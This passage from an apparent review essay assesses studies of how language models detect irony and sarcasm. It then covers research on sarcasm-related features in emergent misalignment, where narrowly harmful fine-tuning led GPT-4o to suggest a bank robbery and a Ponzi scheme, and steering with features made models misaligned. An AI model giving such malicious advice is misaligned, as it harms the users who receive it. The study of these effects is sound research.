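InternVL2.5 with the reasoning prompt shows the suspected error most clearly. It labeled 65% of the sarcastic captions as sarcastic, along with 60% of the mismatched ones but only 17% of the literal ones. It detected a clash but hardly distinguished sarcastic captions from mismatched ones, which people never confused. *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar reliance on conflict in text.

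The other models failed in different ways. When asked the plain question, LLaVA rejected most mismatched captions but called 57% of the literal ones sarcastic, even though they contain no inconsistency. This contradicts the claim by Mukhametsharip and colleagues that LLaVA treated any inconsistency as sarcasm. Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" to almost everything when asked plainly, but its underlying scores ranked sarcastic captions above mismatched ones 90% of the time. The scores therefore contained useful information, but the model's threshold for answering "yes" was too high.

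Detectors may be distinguishing sarcastic captions from others by cues that have nothing to do with the images. In the benchmark, the sarcastic captions are tweets and the others are machine-written, which is why BERT could tell them apart without seeing any picture. When Mukhametsharip and colleagues removed the images, three of the four models also got better at telling sarcastic captions from mismatched ones, though this did not happen when the team rebuilt the benchmark from other collections. Comparisons between kinds of caption therefore can't show that a model understands how the picture and words relate.

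Their edits to single captions avoid this problem because the image and the rest of the caption stay the same. They added a marker such as "lol", a hashtag, or a claim about writing in the image to captions that were merely mismatched. LLaVA correctly rejected 86% of these captions before the edits. Afterward, it rejected 40% of those with an added sarcasm-related word, 51% of those with a social-media marker and 9% of those with the claim about writing. Three people who checked 150 edited captions agreed that the edit left the right answer unchanged in 94% of cases.

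The claim about writing is a harsher test than the others because it describes something that isn't in the picture. A model that accepts it has failed to check the image, which is a different fault from overreacting to "lol". Two of the other models, InternVL2.5 and Idefics2, hardly changed their answers after any of the edits, but they already answered "no" to almost every mismatched caption when given the plain question.

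These four models are small and well behind the best available ones. Mukhametsharip and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters, which got all three captions right for 64% of images, close to people's 68%. It still changed some answers when they added misleading cues.

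## Controlled stories that separate contradiction from intent

Tweets, sitcom scenes and captions give researchers little control over what makes a remark sarcastic. Researchers who write their own stories can change one fact and keep the speaker's words the same. Psychologists have long used this method, and PragMega, the test that PragMega+ extends, brought it to language models.

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) compares seven models with 374 people on stories taken from research on how people differ in pragmatic skill. In one irony story, two children fight constantly in the back seat of a car, and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The reader chooses what he wanted to convey from four answers.

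| Kind of answer | What the father wanted to convey |
|---|---|
| Intended | He doesn't want to listen to the children arguing |
| Literal | He enjoys listening to them fight |
| Associated idea | The air conditioning is keeping them cool |
| Irrelevant | He has remembered his wife's birthday |

In some of PragMega's other tasks, one wrong answer merely shares words with the story. The wrong answer a model picks helps to diagnose its mistake. A model that picks the literal answer has understood the words but not what the speaker meant, while one that picks the answer about air conditioning has probably just associated "pleasant" with cool air.

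The smallest models did no better than chance. The largest approached human accuracy on some tasks, but the models as a group did worst on humour, irony and deliberate breaches of Grice's maxims. When the best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, made a mistake, it usually chose the literal answer. All these models are now long out of date.

Hu and colleagues also altered the stories. When they left only the remark and the question, both people and models lost more accuracy on irony than on any other task, so stock phrases alone were not enough to answer the irony questions. When they shuffled the words of each story, the best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, including irony. A model can apparently pick the right answer from a shuffled story that contains "fighting" and "pleasant", which suggests that it may be reacting to clashing words. Nobody tested people on the shuffled stories,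 and they might also have answered some of the questions correctly.

PragMega can reveal a model that is too literal but not one that too often interprets remarks as ironic, because the ironic answer to its irony questions is always correct. The literal twins in PragMega+ partly fix this, but a model could still get both the ironic and literal versions right by checking whether the speaker praises something bad. Testing whether a model considers the speaker's aims requires remarks that contradict the facts without being ironic, such as lies.

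### One evening in fourteen versions

Guo, Sun and Guan included lies in their study, *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*. They started with ten stories from a brain-imaging study of irony. In one, Amy and Cathy sing together in an opera, and after the show Amy says, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." The researchers wrote 14 versions of each story, 140 in all.

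| What they varied | The versions of the singers' story |
|---|---|
| How badly the evening went, from grade 0 to grade 4 | Long applause; polite applause; Cathy goes off key in one solo; both often sing off key and people chuckle; Amy's voice cracks, Cathy trips and people boo |
| Surface cues | Quotation marks around "superb"; a line break before the remark; "However" before the bad news |
| Echo | Cathy says before the show that she believes they will be superb |
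| Shared knowledge | The story states that both singers know they did badly; Amy speaks to Bob, who waited in a bar; the same, and the story states that Bob knows nothing about the show |
| Lies | Amy speaks to a strict director who may dismiss singers for mistakes; the same, and the story states that she doesn't want to be blamed |

Every version outside the first row uses the grade 3 evening, when both women often sing off key. Amy's words never change, apart from the added quotation marks, so any difference in how readers interpret the remark must come from the situation.

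The researchers collected valid responses from 300 native Chinese speakers, who each read 14 stories in Chinese. They also tested ten model configurations: GPT-4o, GPT-5, two Gemini models, two Claude models, two Grok models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with and without step-by-step reasoning. People and models answered five questions about each remark. The table compares their accuracy with the score from always giving the more common answer.

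| Question | People | Models | Always the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6% | 68.9% | 57.1% |
| Does the speaker believe things went well? | 90.0% | 96.7% | 85.7% |
| Does she want the listener to think so? | 73.2% | 83.6% | 57.1% |
| Will the listener think so? | 76.2% | 82.3% | 57.1% |
| Does she expect the listener to think so? | 76.0% | 84.1% | 57.1% |

Models did better than people on every question about beliefs and aims but worse on irony. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models lack the second-order theory of mind that irony requires. That conclusion is odd, because models did better than people on the second-order question in the last row, about what the speaker expects somebody else to think.

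The belief scores are less impressive than they look. In every version, Amy knows how things went because she was on stage, so a model can answer the belief question from the facts of the story without considering her mind. The set has no mistaken speaker, such as a singer who couldn't hear herself and sincerely thought the evening had gone well. A model that only checked the facts would get the belief question wrong in that case.

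There is also direct evidence that models can pass belief tests by detecting mismatches with reality. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how language models handle stories about false beliefs, mainly using Qwen2.5-14B. They found that one group of internal components tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another retrieves the answer. The same pattern appeared in tasks about out-of-date photographs, which involve nobody's perspective. A general mismatch detector would help with many belief questions, and it would respond to both irony and lies.

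### Sensitivity and criterion

Accuracy doesn't show which way a judge tends to err. To find out, Guo and colleagues used signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well a judge can tell two things apart from how readily the judge says "yes". The theory assumes that each remark gives the judge an impression of irony, usually stronger for ironic remarks, and that the judge says "ironic" when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of ironic and non-ironic remarks. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a negative one means the judge says "ironic" readily.

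The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of ironic remarks that the judge calls ironic, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of other remarks that the judge calls ironic. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, because half of the curve lies below its middle, and z(0.98) is 2.05, because 98% of the curve lies below a point 2.05 standard deviations above the middle.

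A judge with a hit rate of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0.60 has z values of 2.05 and 0.25, so d′ is 1.80 and c is −1.15. This judge can tell ironic remarks from the others fairly well but says "ironic" far too often. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, it would catch 82% of the ironic remarks and wrongly flag only 18% of the others.

These are some of the study's values for the irony question.

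| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.38 | 1.42 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.67 | 2.07 | −1.46 |
| Grok-4 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.81 | −1.34 |
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.76 | −1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.82 | −1.59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.99 | 0.78 | 1.71 | −1.64 |

All ten model configurations had higher sensitivity than people but a much lower threshold for calling a remark ironic. Together they missed about six of 800 ironic remarks and wrongly labeled about 430 of 600 other remarks ironic. Guo and colleagues describe this as superior sensitivity undermined by an aggressive decision bias.

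The sensitivity values (d′) depend heavily on small differences in hit rates near 100%. The reported figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught all 80 ironic remarks and Grok-4 caught 79, and that both wrongly flagged 40 of the other 60, so a single remark accounts for the whole gap between 2.07 and 1.81. The comparison is also unfair to people, because pooling the answers of 300 judges who used different thresholds tends to lower d′.

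Working out which versions count as ironic reveals a more serious problem. The study doesn't list them, but its totals fit one natural reading, in which eight versions are ironic and the other six are the two successful evenings (grades 0 and 1), the two remarks to Bob and the two lies to the director.

A rule could ignore Amy's aims and label her remark ironic whenever she praises an evening on which something went wrong. It would catch all 80 ironic remarks, but it would also flag every remark to Bob or the director, giving 40 false alarms on the 60 non-ironic remarks. With the usual small correction for a perfect hit rate, the rule scores a d′ of 2.07 and a c of −1.46, the same values as Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model had more hits or fewer false alarms than this rule.

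The match doesn't prove that Gemini follows the rule, because some of its 40 errors may have come from other stories. The models' average irony rating was 0.38 even for the evening with polite applause, where nothing had gone wrong. But the match means that a system can exceed human sensitivity on this test without considering what anybody wants.

The models' ratings also cast doubt on the idea that their threshold for calling a statement ironic is too low. Raising it would reduce false alarms only if models rated lies as less ironic than ironic remarks, and they rate the two almost the same.

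### Lies that models still call ironic

Guo and colleagues' main finding, which they call "intent-irony decoupling", is that models detect the speaker's intent but hardly use it when they judge irony.

The clearest evidence comes from the version in which Amy doesn't want the director to blame her. The models' average estimate that she wants her listener to think well of the show rose from 0.14 in the ordinary ironic version to 0.91 in this one, while people's rose from 0.25 to 0.75. The models therefore detected the lie at least as well as people did.

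Irony ratings should then have fallen sharply, because a liar doesn't want to be found out. They fell by 2.21 for people and about 0.83 for models, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p) for a probability p. The models' average rating started at about 0.94, so it fell only to about 0.87. People's average started no higher than 0.85, so it fell below 0.4. In effect, the models rated it very probable both that Amy wanted to fool the director and that she was being ironic.

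The versions with Bob gave a similar result. Both people and models thought Amy was more likely to want to make a good impression when her listener had missed the show, especially when the story stated that he knew nothing about it. People therefore lowered their irony ratings, but models barely did. On Clark and Gerrig's account, the listener's knowledge matters because a hearer who doesn't know the facts cannot see through the pretense.

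The models did not always identify the speaker's aims, though. Across the ten configurations, their average hit rate on the question of what the speaker wants was 0.68. If they got all 20 sincere remarks right, they recognised the wish to give a good impression in only about half of the 40 stories with an ignorant listener or a lie. They did best when the story stated the speaker's motive. If a model misreads Amy as joking with Bob, it is consistent for it to call her remark ironic, so the error lies in identifying her intent, not in using it.

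Step-by-step reasoning didn't help DeepSeek-V3.1, the one model that Guo and colleagues tested both ways. It wrongly flagged 45 of the 60 remarks with reasoning and 44 without.

### How far the finding holds up

The models' irony ratings were so high that they had little room to rise. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling for quotation marks, which raised people's ratings more than models'. The ceiling also weakens their conclusion that models don't process irony as echoic theory describes. They base it on the models' weak response to Cathy's earlier boast, but echoing the boast should make the remark seem more ironic, and models already rated the version without an echo about 0.94. The ceiling can't explain the results for lies, where ratings needed to fall and had plenty of room to.

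The accuracy figures depend on the answer key, but the decoupling doesn't, because it compares two sets of ratings. In some versions, it is debatable whether the remark is ironic. On the grade 2 evening, Amy sang well and Cathy went off key in one solo. Amy's praise could be mockery, but it could also be kindness or a fair view of her own part. If the key counts this version as ironic, as the totals imply, models get credit for the near-certain ratings that Guo and colleagues criticise as premature.

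Asking about irony requires a shared meaning of the word, which the models' prompt doesn't supply. Models are asked for the probability that the remark "constitutes irony or sarcasm", with no explanation that an ironist wants to be understood. A reader might find it ironic, in the situational sense, that a singer boasts to her director after the audience laughed at her. People under time pressure made a related mistake about Anaïs's message to David. A model might understand the difference between a lie and a joke but use the word "irony" loosely. Researchers could check this by adding a one-sentence definition to the prompt.

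The prompt also asks for all five ratings at once, and it tells the model to keep its irony rating consistent with its belief and intent ratings when the speaker's words and true attitude differ. If the instruction asks only for consistency, the result is worse for the models, since they were told to be consistent and weren't. But it can also be read as calling for a high irony rating whenever words and attitude differ, as they do in every lie. Asking each question in a separate session would remove the ambiguity.

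People may have had an advantage over the models because they could compare versions of the same story. Each participant read 14 stories drawn from only ten originals, so everyone read some of them in more than one version. Reading about Amy and Cathy in the dressing room and then about Amy and the director makes the change of listener easy to notice. The models received each story in a separate session.

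Translation is a smaller concern. The researchers translated the stories from English into Chinese, then back again to check them. People and models both judged the Chinese text, so awkward wording alone can't explain why they differed, although it could hurt models that learned mostly from English. A newer benchmark, *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), adapted PragMega's stories into Mandarin and tested eight models in both languages. Average accuracy on the irony stories was 65.67% in each, which suggests that language matters little for this kind of story.

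The study's most important limit is its narrow range of stories. In all ten, something goes wrong and a speaker then says something positive about it. None has a negative remark after a success, and none depends on private history, as the remark about Ben's repairs does. The study therefore shows that these models confuse lies with one familiar kind of irony, but not how they handle irony in general.

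Guo and colleagues suggest that future systems may need separate modules that track people's beliefs, but this doesn't follow well from their own diagnosis. If models already rate beliefs and aims more accurately than people do, such a module would mostly duplicate ratings they can already produce. The models would instead need something that makes them use those ratings when they judge irony.

### Models that take sarcasm literally

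Other recent tests have found the opposite fault. For *VakyArth*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and tested five models with 8 to 111 billion parameters. In a Punjabi example, someone arrives late and their aunt says the VIP has come, so the program can start. A native speaker hears a dig at the lateness, but all five models took the remark as a warm welcome.

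The multiple-choice questions offered four answers, and the wrong ones often included a literal reading. When models answered wrongly, they chose the literal reading 59.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a random choice among three wrong answers. In another task, models had to say whether a second sentence followed from a remark, contradicted it or did neither. When the right answer was "contradicts", they said "follows" 53.8% of the time and "contradicts" only 23.1% of the time. The second sentence was often the literal reading of a figurative remark, so the models were taking the remark at face value.

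Random choice is a weak baseline here because a literal reading is usually the most plausible wrong answer, and people who miss the point would probably choose it too. VakyArth didn't report how people erred. It also gave no separate score for sarcasm, which was one of many things it tested, alongside polite refusals, kinship terms and words such as "tomorrow".

PILAPS compares the errors of models and people. It includes irony from long exchanges in two sitcoms, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Mandarin, and ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions as the models. Literal readings made up 54% of the models' errors on English irony and 45% of people's, compared with 76% and 15% in Mandarin. The human percentages come from only 29 errors in English and 20 in Mandarin, so the English difference could easily be chance, though the Mandarin difference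 is large enough that chance is a less likely explanation.

*Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*, by Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy, compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3, with a small group of people. It uses 56 stories, each with a sincere and a sarcastic version that end in the same remark. Sometimes the two versions differ by only one word, such as "slowly" and "quickly". The researchers asked both yes-or-no and open questions about the facts of each story and about the speaker's meaning.

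| | GPT-4 | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the story | 89.28% | 95.55% | 94.20% |
| Questions about sarcasm | 84.82% | 93.30% | 91.51% |

The drop from the first row to the second is larger for GPT-4 than for o3 or people, which suggests that GPT-4 had trouble partly with sarcasm itself. The human participants weren't native speakers, and Tamás and colleagues caution against concluding that o3 surpassed human understanding.

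They also conclude that closed questions push models, and GPT-4 in particular, towards literal readings. They base this on GPT-4's scores of 84.82% on closed questions and 89.28% on open ones, a difference of ten answers out of 224. But accuracy doesn't show whether GPT-4 took sarcastic remarks as sincere or sincere ones as sarcastic, and Tamás and colleagues leave the count of each error to future work. Every sarcastic remark in their stories has a sincere counterpart, so they could calculate d′ and c.

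### What a summary of Grice adds

If models are too literal, it might help to remind them that people often mean more than they say. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, tested this on five of PragMega's tasks. One prompt asked only for the answer, and another asked the model to think step by step. Others summarized either Grice's theory or relevance theory (Sperber and Wilson's general account of communication) and asked the model to reason accordingly.

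On the irony stories, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.69 when it gave only an answer, 0.86 with step-by-step reasoning, and 0.92 with a prompt based on either theory. Step-by-step reasoning alone helped other models less reliably. It lowered the accuracy of phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, from 0.74 to 0.67, while the Gricean prompt raised it to 0.90.

Any elaborate prompt might improve a model's answers, so Sato and colleagues tried several controls. Across all five tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.842 when asked only for an answer, 0.940 with the Gricean summary, and 0.840 when told to reason by graph theory, a branch of mathematics. They also made up a theory, "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", in which anything said within 50 centimetres of the hearer is a command. GPT-4o scored 0.869 with the full description of this theory and 0.900 with only its name, almost the same as the 0.902 it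 scored with only the name of Grice's theory.

Part of the gain therefore seems to come from any hint that the task concerns pragmatics, and part from the content of the summary of Grice. According to that summary, when a remark seems to break a conversational rule, the speaker must mean something more or different. This is always good advice on PragMega's irony stories, so the gain could reflect better reasoning or just a greater readiness to choose the non-literal answer.

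PragMega's stories about deceit partly test whether a model can separate contradiction from intent. In one, a boy switches off the television, picks up a textbook and tells his mother that he has been reading. Grice's theory assumes that speakers cooperate, but the boy is not cooperating, so a model that applied the theory mechanically might misinterpret him.

| Model | Irony, answer only | Irony, Gricean prompt | Deceit, answer only | Deceit, Gricean prompt |
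|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The two smallest models improved on irony and got worse on deceit, as one would expect if the prompt made them look for hidden messages everywhere. The larger models improved on irony with little or no loss on deceit, so they probably applied the theory more selectively. The evidence is limited because the deceit stories offer no ironic answer, so a model that interpreted the boy as joking could not choose that answer.

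PILAPS found a similar pattern with prompts. Asking models to consider the speaker's mental state reduced the share of their errors that were literal, while general step-by-step reasoning increased it, in both languages and for both kinds of material. But on the purpose-written stories, the errors mostly moved from the literal answer to other wrong answers, so a model can learn to reject the literal meaning without working out what the speaker meant.

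### Why the errors point both ways

GPT-4o missed irony on one test and saw it where there was none on another, so differences between models don't fully explain these errors. When asked only for an answer on PragMega, it missed 31% of the ironic remarks. In the study of the singers, it missed none of the 80 ironic remarks but called 45 of the other 60 ironic.

Part of the answer is that each test can record only some errors. In PragMega's irony stories, and in the VakyArth questions behind the 59.1% figure, the literal reading is always wrong, so these tests can reveal only overly literal readings. A model that saw irony everywhere would look perfect on the PragMega stories and could not add to the 59.1%. In the singers' study, the ironic versions are so blatant that the models almost never missed one. Nearly all the difficult items are remarks that aren't ironic, so the study mostly reveals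 cases where models see irony that isn't there.

The wording of the question probably matters too. Guo and colleagues asked for the probability of irony, which introduces the idea to the model. The PragMega questions are about what the speaker wanted to convey and never mention irony. The Gemini model that called almost every text ironic had also been asked directly about irony. Nobody in these studies asked the same model both questions about the same stories, so the size of this effect is unknown.

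A single weakness could also produce both errors. A model that relies mainly on a visible contradiction between the remark and the facts of the story will call Amy's lie ironic because it contradicts those facts. It will take the Punjabi aunt at face value because nothing in the story contradicts her. Her relative has arrived, and the program can start. Attardo would say that her remark is inappropriate without being false, since nobody treats a relative who arrives late as an honoured guest. To recognise the sarcasm, a model must know that custom and guess that the aunt is annoyed.

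This explanation fits the lies and the aunt well but doesn't cover every case. The father in PragMega contradicts the facts of his story as plainly as Amy does, but GPT-4o missed almost a third of such remarks when it had to answer immediately. It caught most of them when it could reason first, so it evidently had the information it needed. For those stories, the demand for an instant answer and the lack of any mention of irony explain the errors better than a hidden contradiction does.

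The newest models in these tests have largely stopped reading irony literally. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 97% in English and 96% in Mandarin on the irony stories written for PILAPS, even though Cao and colleagues had turned off or minimised its built-in reasoning. On irony from the sitcoms, it scored 95% in both languages, compared with 85% and 90% for native speakers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored between 78% and 85%, and the small Llama models often did little better than chance.

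These scores still don't measure over-detection, because the irony questions in PILAPS keep PragMega's design. Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored 100% in English on the deceit stories, so it can recognise a lie when the answer options include the liar's motive and none describes a joke. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) found that many models judge remarks better than they produce suitable ones in other pragmatic tasks, which is a reason for caution about such formats.

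A fairer test of these models would mix the two sets of stories. For each story, the model would choose whether the speaker wants the listener to see the joke (irony) or to be fooled (deceit). A model that relied on contradiction could not tell which, because the speaker's words contradict the facts in both sets.

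## Sarcasm features inside models and their effect on behaviour

A model that calls Amy's lie to her director ironic may have confused lying with joking, or it may only use the word "irony" loosely. Its answers alone can't show which. Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. Researchers investigating why some models turn malicious have found patterns of activity that accompany sarcasm in several models.

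### Features and steering

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, most of which mean little by themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large stock. For GPT-4o, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a stock of 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active at any one word. Roughly,

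x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the model's list of numbers, d₁ is the direction of the first feature (a fixed list of the same length), and a₁ is how active that feature is. All but 64 of the activities are zero. Training adjusts the directions to bring the sum as close to x as possible.

The autoencoder learns its features without labels. Researchers name a feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most, so a name such as "sarcasm" is an interpretation.

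To find out whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers steer with it. They add a multiple of its direction to the model's numbers at every word:

x′ = x + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If this changes the model's answers, the feature influences the behaviour. The model produces gibberish when α is too large, so Wang and colleagues used the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less.

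### From bad advice to sarcasm

In emergent misalignment, further training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects too. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues looked for the features behind this change. They put 44 questions to GPT-4o before and after harmful training, took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, and steered the original model with each. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers. The strongest of these concerned toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and the next three sarcasm. Three others were loosely related to sarcasm: descriptions of what not to do, understatement, and scathing reviews.

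| Feature | Web texts that activate it most | Chats that activate it most |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic advice | Long passages of mock advice, such as steps for an executive who wants a hostile workplace | Requests for toxic replies; tasks that call for the opposite of a good answer, such as a description of a bad password |
| Sarcasm and satire | Reports of sarcasm, such as an article about a football coach whose answers were "laced with sarcasm" | Requests for an article in a sarcastic style |
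| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic lines in stories and dialogues, such as a designer "delighted" to work for more vague promises of payment | Role-play in which the model speaks as a sarcastic character |

Strengthening any of the ten features made GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening them in the harmfully trained versions reduced such answers. The toxic feature led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, whereas the sarcasm and satire feature could cause factual errors. The "sarcasm in fiction" feature had the most influence on how often answers were satirical or absurd.

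The effect also depended on how obvious the bad advice was. Some training sets contained obviously wrong advice, often to the point of caricature, such as telling a person never to see a doctor. This advice tended to activate the sarcasm and satire feature and the sarcasm in fiction feature, and models trained on it gave more satirical or absurd answers. Other sets contained subtly wrong advice, which tended to activate the understatement feature.

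Wang and colleagues explain this by the characters a model learns to imitate from its original training text. Somebody who tells you never to see a doctor is probably either malicious or joking, so training on such advice strengthens malicious and sarcastic characters, along with their other habits. In support, they showed that strengthening the toxic feature made the original model better at predicting the bad advice, before any harmful training. This is less direct evidence about sarcasm because the check used the toxic feature.

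Some of the answers scored as misaligned may have been ironic. The GPT-4o grader had a separate category for satire, but its instructions ruled out that category for harmful answers, even if the model seemed to be joking. A sarcastic suggestion to rob a bank would therefore count as misaligned. That is a reasonable rule for safety, since a user might not get the joke, but it means the score doesn't separate models that recommend harm from models that mock the idea.

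### Mocking features in four more models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four smaller models with public parameters. They trained one copy of each model on harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field, to cancel out features that rose only because of the subject. In all four models, training on harmful advice strengthened features for a mocking tone, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. It weakened features for refusals, safety guidance and the assistant's identity.

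The researchers then steered the well-behaved copies, which gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time without steering. The table compares a sarcasm feature from each model with that model's most effective feature of any kind.

| Model | Sarcasm feature | Misaligned answers with it | Misaligned answers with the most effective feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Sarcastic asides | 11% | 62% |
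| Gemma 2 9B | Sarcastic praise | 10% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 10% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Irreverent parody | 9% | 25% |

Each figure for a sarcasm feature represents 22 to 27 answers out of 240. Randomly chosen features, tested in three of the models, averaged 0.2% or less, so the effect of the sarcasm features is real but modest compared with that of the villainous features.

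Vetter and colleagues chose candidate features partly because their labels mentioned sarcasm or mockery, as Wang's results had suggested, so they were already looking for sarcasm when they found that some of these features steer behaviour. The rise in feature activity after harmful training is more independent evidence. In Gemma 2, a sarcastic-praise feature was among the five, out of 131,000, whose activity rose most in all three fields. But steering with it had one of the weaker effects, so harmful training can strengthen sarcasm without sarcasm being the main cause of the misalignment.

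Weakening these features in the harmfully trained copies gave mixed results. In the Qwen model trained on legal advice, weakening the feature for exaggerated sarcastic praise cut misaligned answers from 21% to 5%. In Gemma 3, weakening the feature for sarcastic asides cut misaligned answers only from 25% to 21%.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that activated each feature most strongly. They used an open collection because the models' training data is secret. The documents for villainous features clustered around a few topics, while those for sarcasm features varied widely in topic and genre and shared only irony, mockery and cynical criticism.

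### Training a sarcastic character

If harmful training works partly by strengthening sarcastic characters, a model that already plays one might be easier to corrupt. *Context Awareness*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a relevant experiment on versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that had each been through character training. This method starts from a written list of traits and trains the model to show them in many situations and to reflect on its own behaviour. The characters included good, humorous, mathematical and sarcastic ones.

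The researchers then trained each version on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. (In one passage of the post, the harmful data is insecure code, but the detailed specification lists that as a fourth dataset, which had too little effect to include in the main results.) They asked eight general questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and collected 1,200 answers per character. GPT-4.1-mini rated from 0 to 100 how well each answer fitted human values, and a score of 30 or less counted as critically misaligned.

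On Qwen, 5.3% of the sarcastic character's answers were critically misaligned, compared with 7.0% for a model without character training. Its average score was 85.4, compared with 80.0 without character training. On Llama, 17.2% of the sarcastic character's answers were critically misaligned, and its average score was 65.9, compared with 85.0 without character training. The good and loving characters gave no critically misaligned answers on Llama.

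The evidence that sarcasm protected Qwen is weak. The fall from 7.0% to 5.3% is about 20 answers out of 1,200, which could be chance. Every other character also lowered the rate, even one trained to be covertly malicious. Commenters pointed out that the experiment lacked a control model given the same amount of neutral training before the harmful training, which matters because any extra training might make a model harder to shift. The researchers said they were planning such controls, including a character with bland traits, such as answering questions when asked.

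That gap matters less for Llama. Most of the other characters had the same kind of training and ended up safer, so the training procedure by itself doesn't explain why the sarcastic one got so much worse. The judge is a more serious problem, because it received one general question about human values and no guidance on irony. If the sarcastic Llama answered a question about quick money with "Oh yes, rob a bank, that always ends well", a judge that missed the irony might mark the warning as dangerous advice. The post says that three other judge models ranked the characters consistently in preliminary checks, but models can misread irony in the same way. A commenter recommended comparing the judge with several human raters.

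Misread jokes probably don't explain the whole result. One of the researchers found that Llama's worst answers often opened with "Oh yes" or "Ah yes" and continued in a tone of contempt. Qwen's worst answers were rarely sarcastic and more often directly authoritarian, for example about the roles of men and women. The researcher suggested training a character whose traits keep irony separate from contempt, then testing it on obviously and subtly bad advice. If contempt caused the harm, that character should resist the harmful training better than the original sarcastic one.

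### What the features might encode

Sarcasm features might encode a mocking tone, a type of character who uses it, or a gap between what a speaker says and what they mean.

The varied documents that Vetter and colleagues found suggest that the model represents sarcasm as a tone, since a scornful film review and a scornful political column have little else in common. Wang and colleagues favour the view that it represents a character. They call the three features "sarcastic persona" features because requests to act as a sarcastic assistant activate them strongly, and they note that many of the ten features seem to track properties shared across long stretches of text. Directions that represent a character can affect behaviour. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) took a direction for a misaligned character, though not specifically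 a sarcastic one, from one version of Qwen2.5-32B. When they added it to another version that shared only the first one's original training, 2.8% of the second model's answers became misaligned.

Some evidence also hints at the third reading. The description of a bad password that activates the sarcastic advice feature reverses good advice without any mockery. Researchers can also calculate which words a feature makes more likely. For GPT-4o's sarcasm and satire feature, these include "fake" and "pretend", as Clark and Gerrig's pretense theory might predict. For Gemma 2's sarcastic praise feature, they include "super", "lie" and "Gegenteil", the German for "opposite". But these lists also contain programming terms and fragments of words, and it is easy to pick out the entries that suit a theory.

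One of the researchers behind the forum post conjectured, in a reply to a commenter, that the features track ironic contradiction or expectation violation, not the whole range of sarcastic styles. The post reports no test of this. The texts that activate a feature most can't settle the question, because strongly sarcastic writing usually combines the tone, the character and the gap. The features may also differ from one another, since Wang and colleagues found that their directions are more similar than random ones but not the same. The sarcasm and satire feature may partly track talk about sarcasm, since the article about the football coach describes his sarcasm without being sarcastic.

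An experiment could separate the readings by keeping a sentence fixed and changing its setting. The table shows when a feature should be active under each reading. The last column splits the third reading to distinguish irony from lies.

| Text | Mocking tone | Sarcastic character | Words against belief | Irony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lovely weather", said sincerely in sunshine | No | No | No | No |
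| "Lovely weather", said drily in the rain | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "What pathetic weather", said with scorn in the rain | Yes | No | No | No |
| Someone known for sarcasm gives a stranger correct directions | No | Yes | No | No |
| Amy tells her strict director that the show was superb | No | No | Yes | No |

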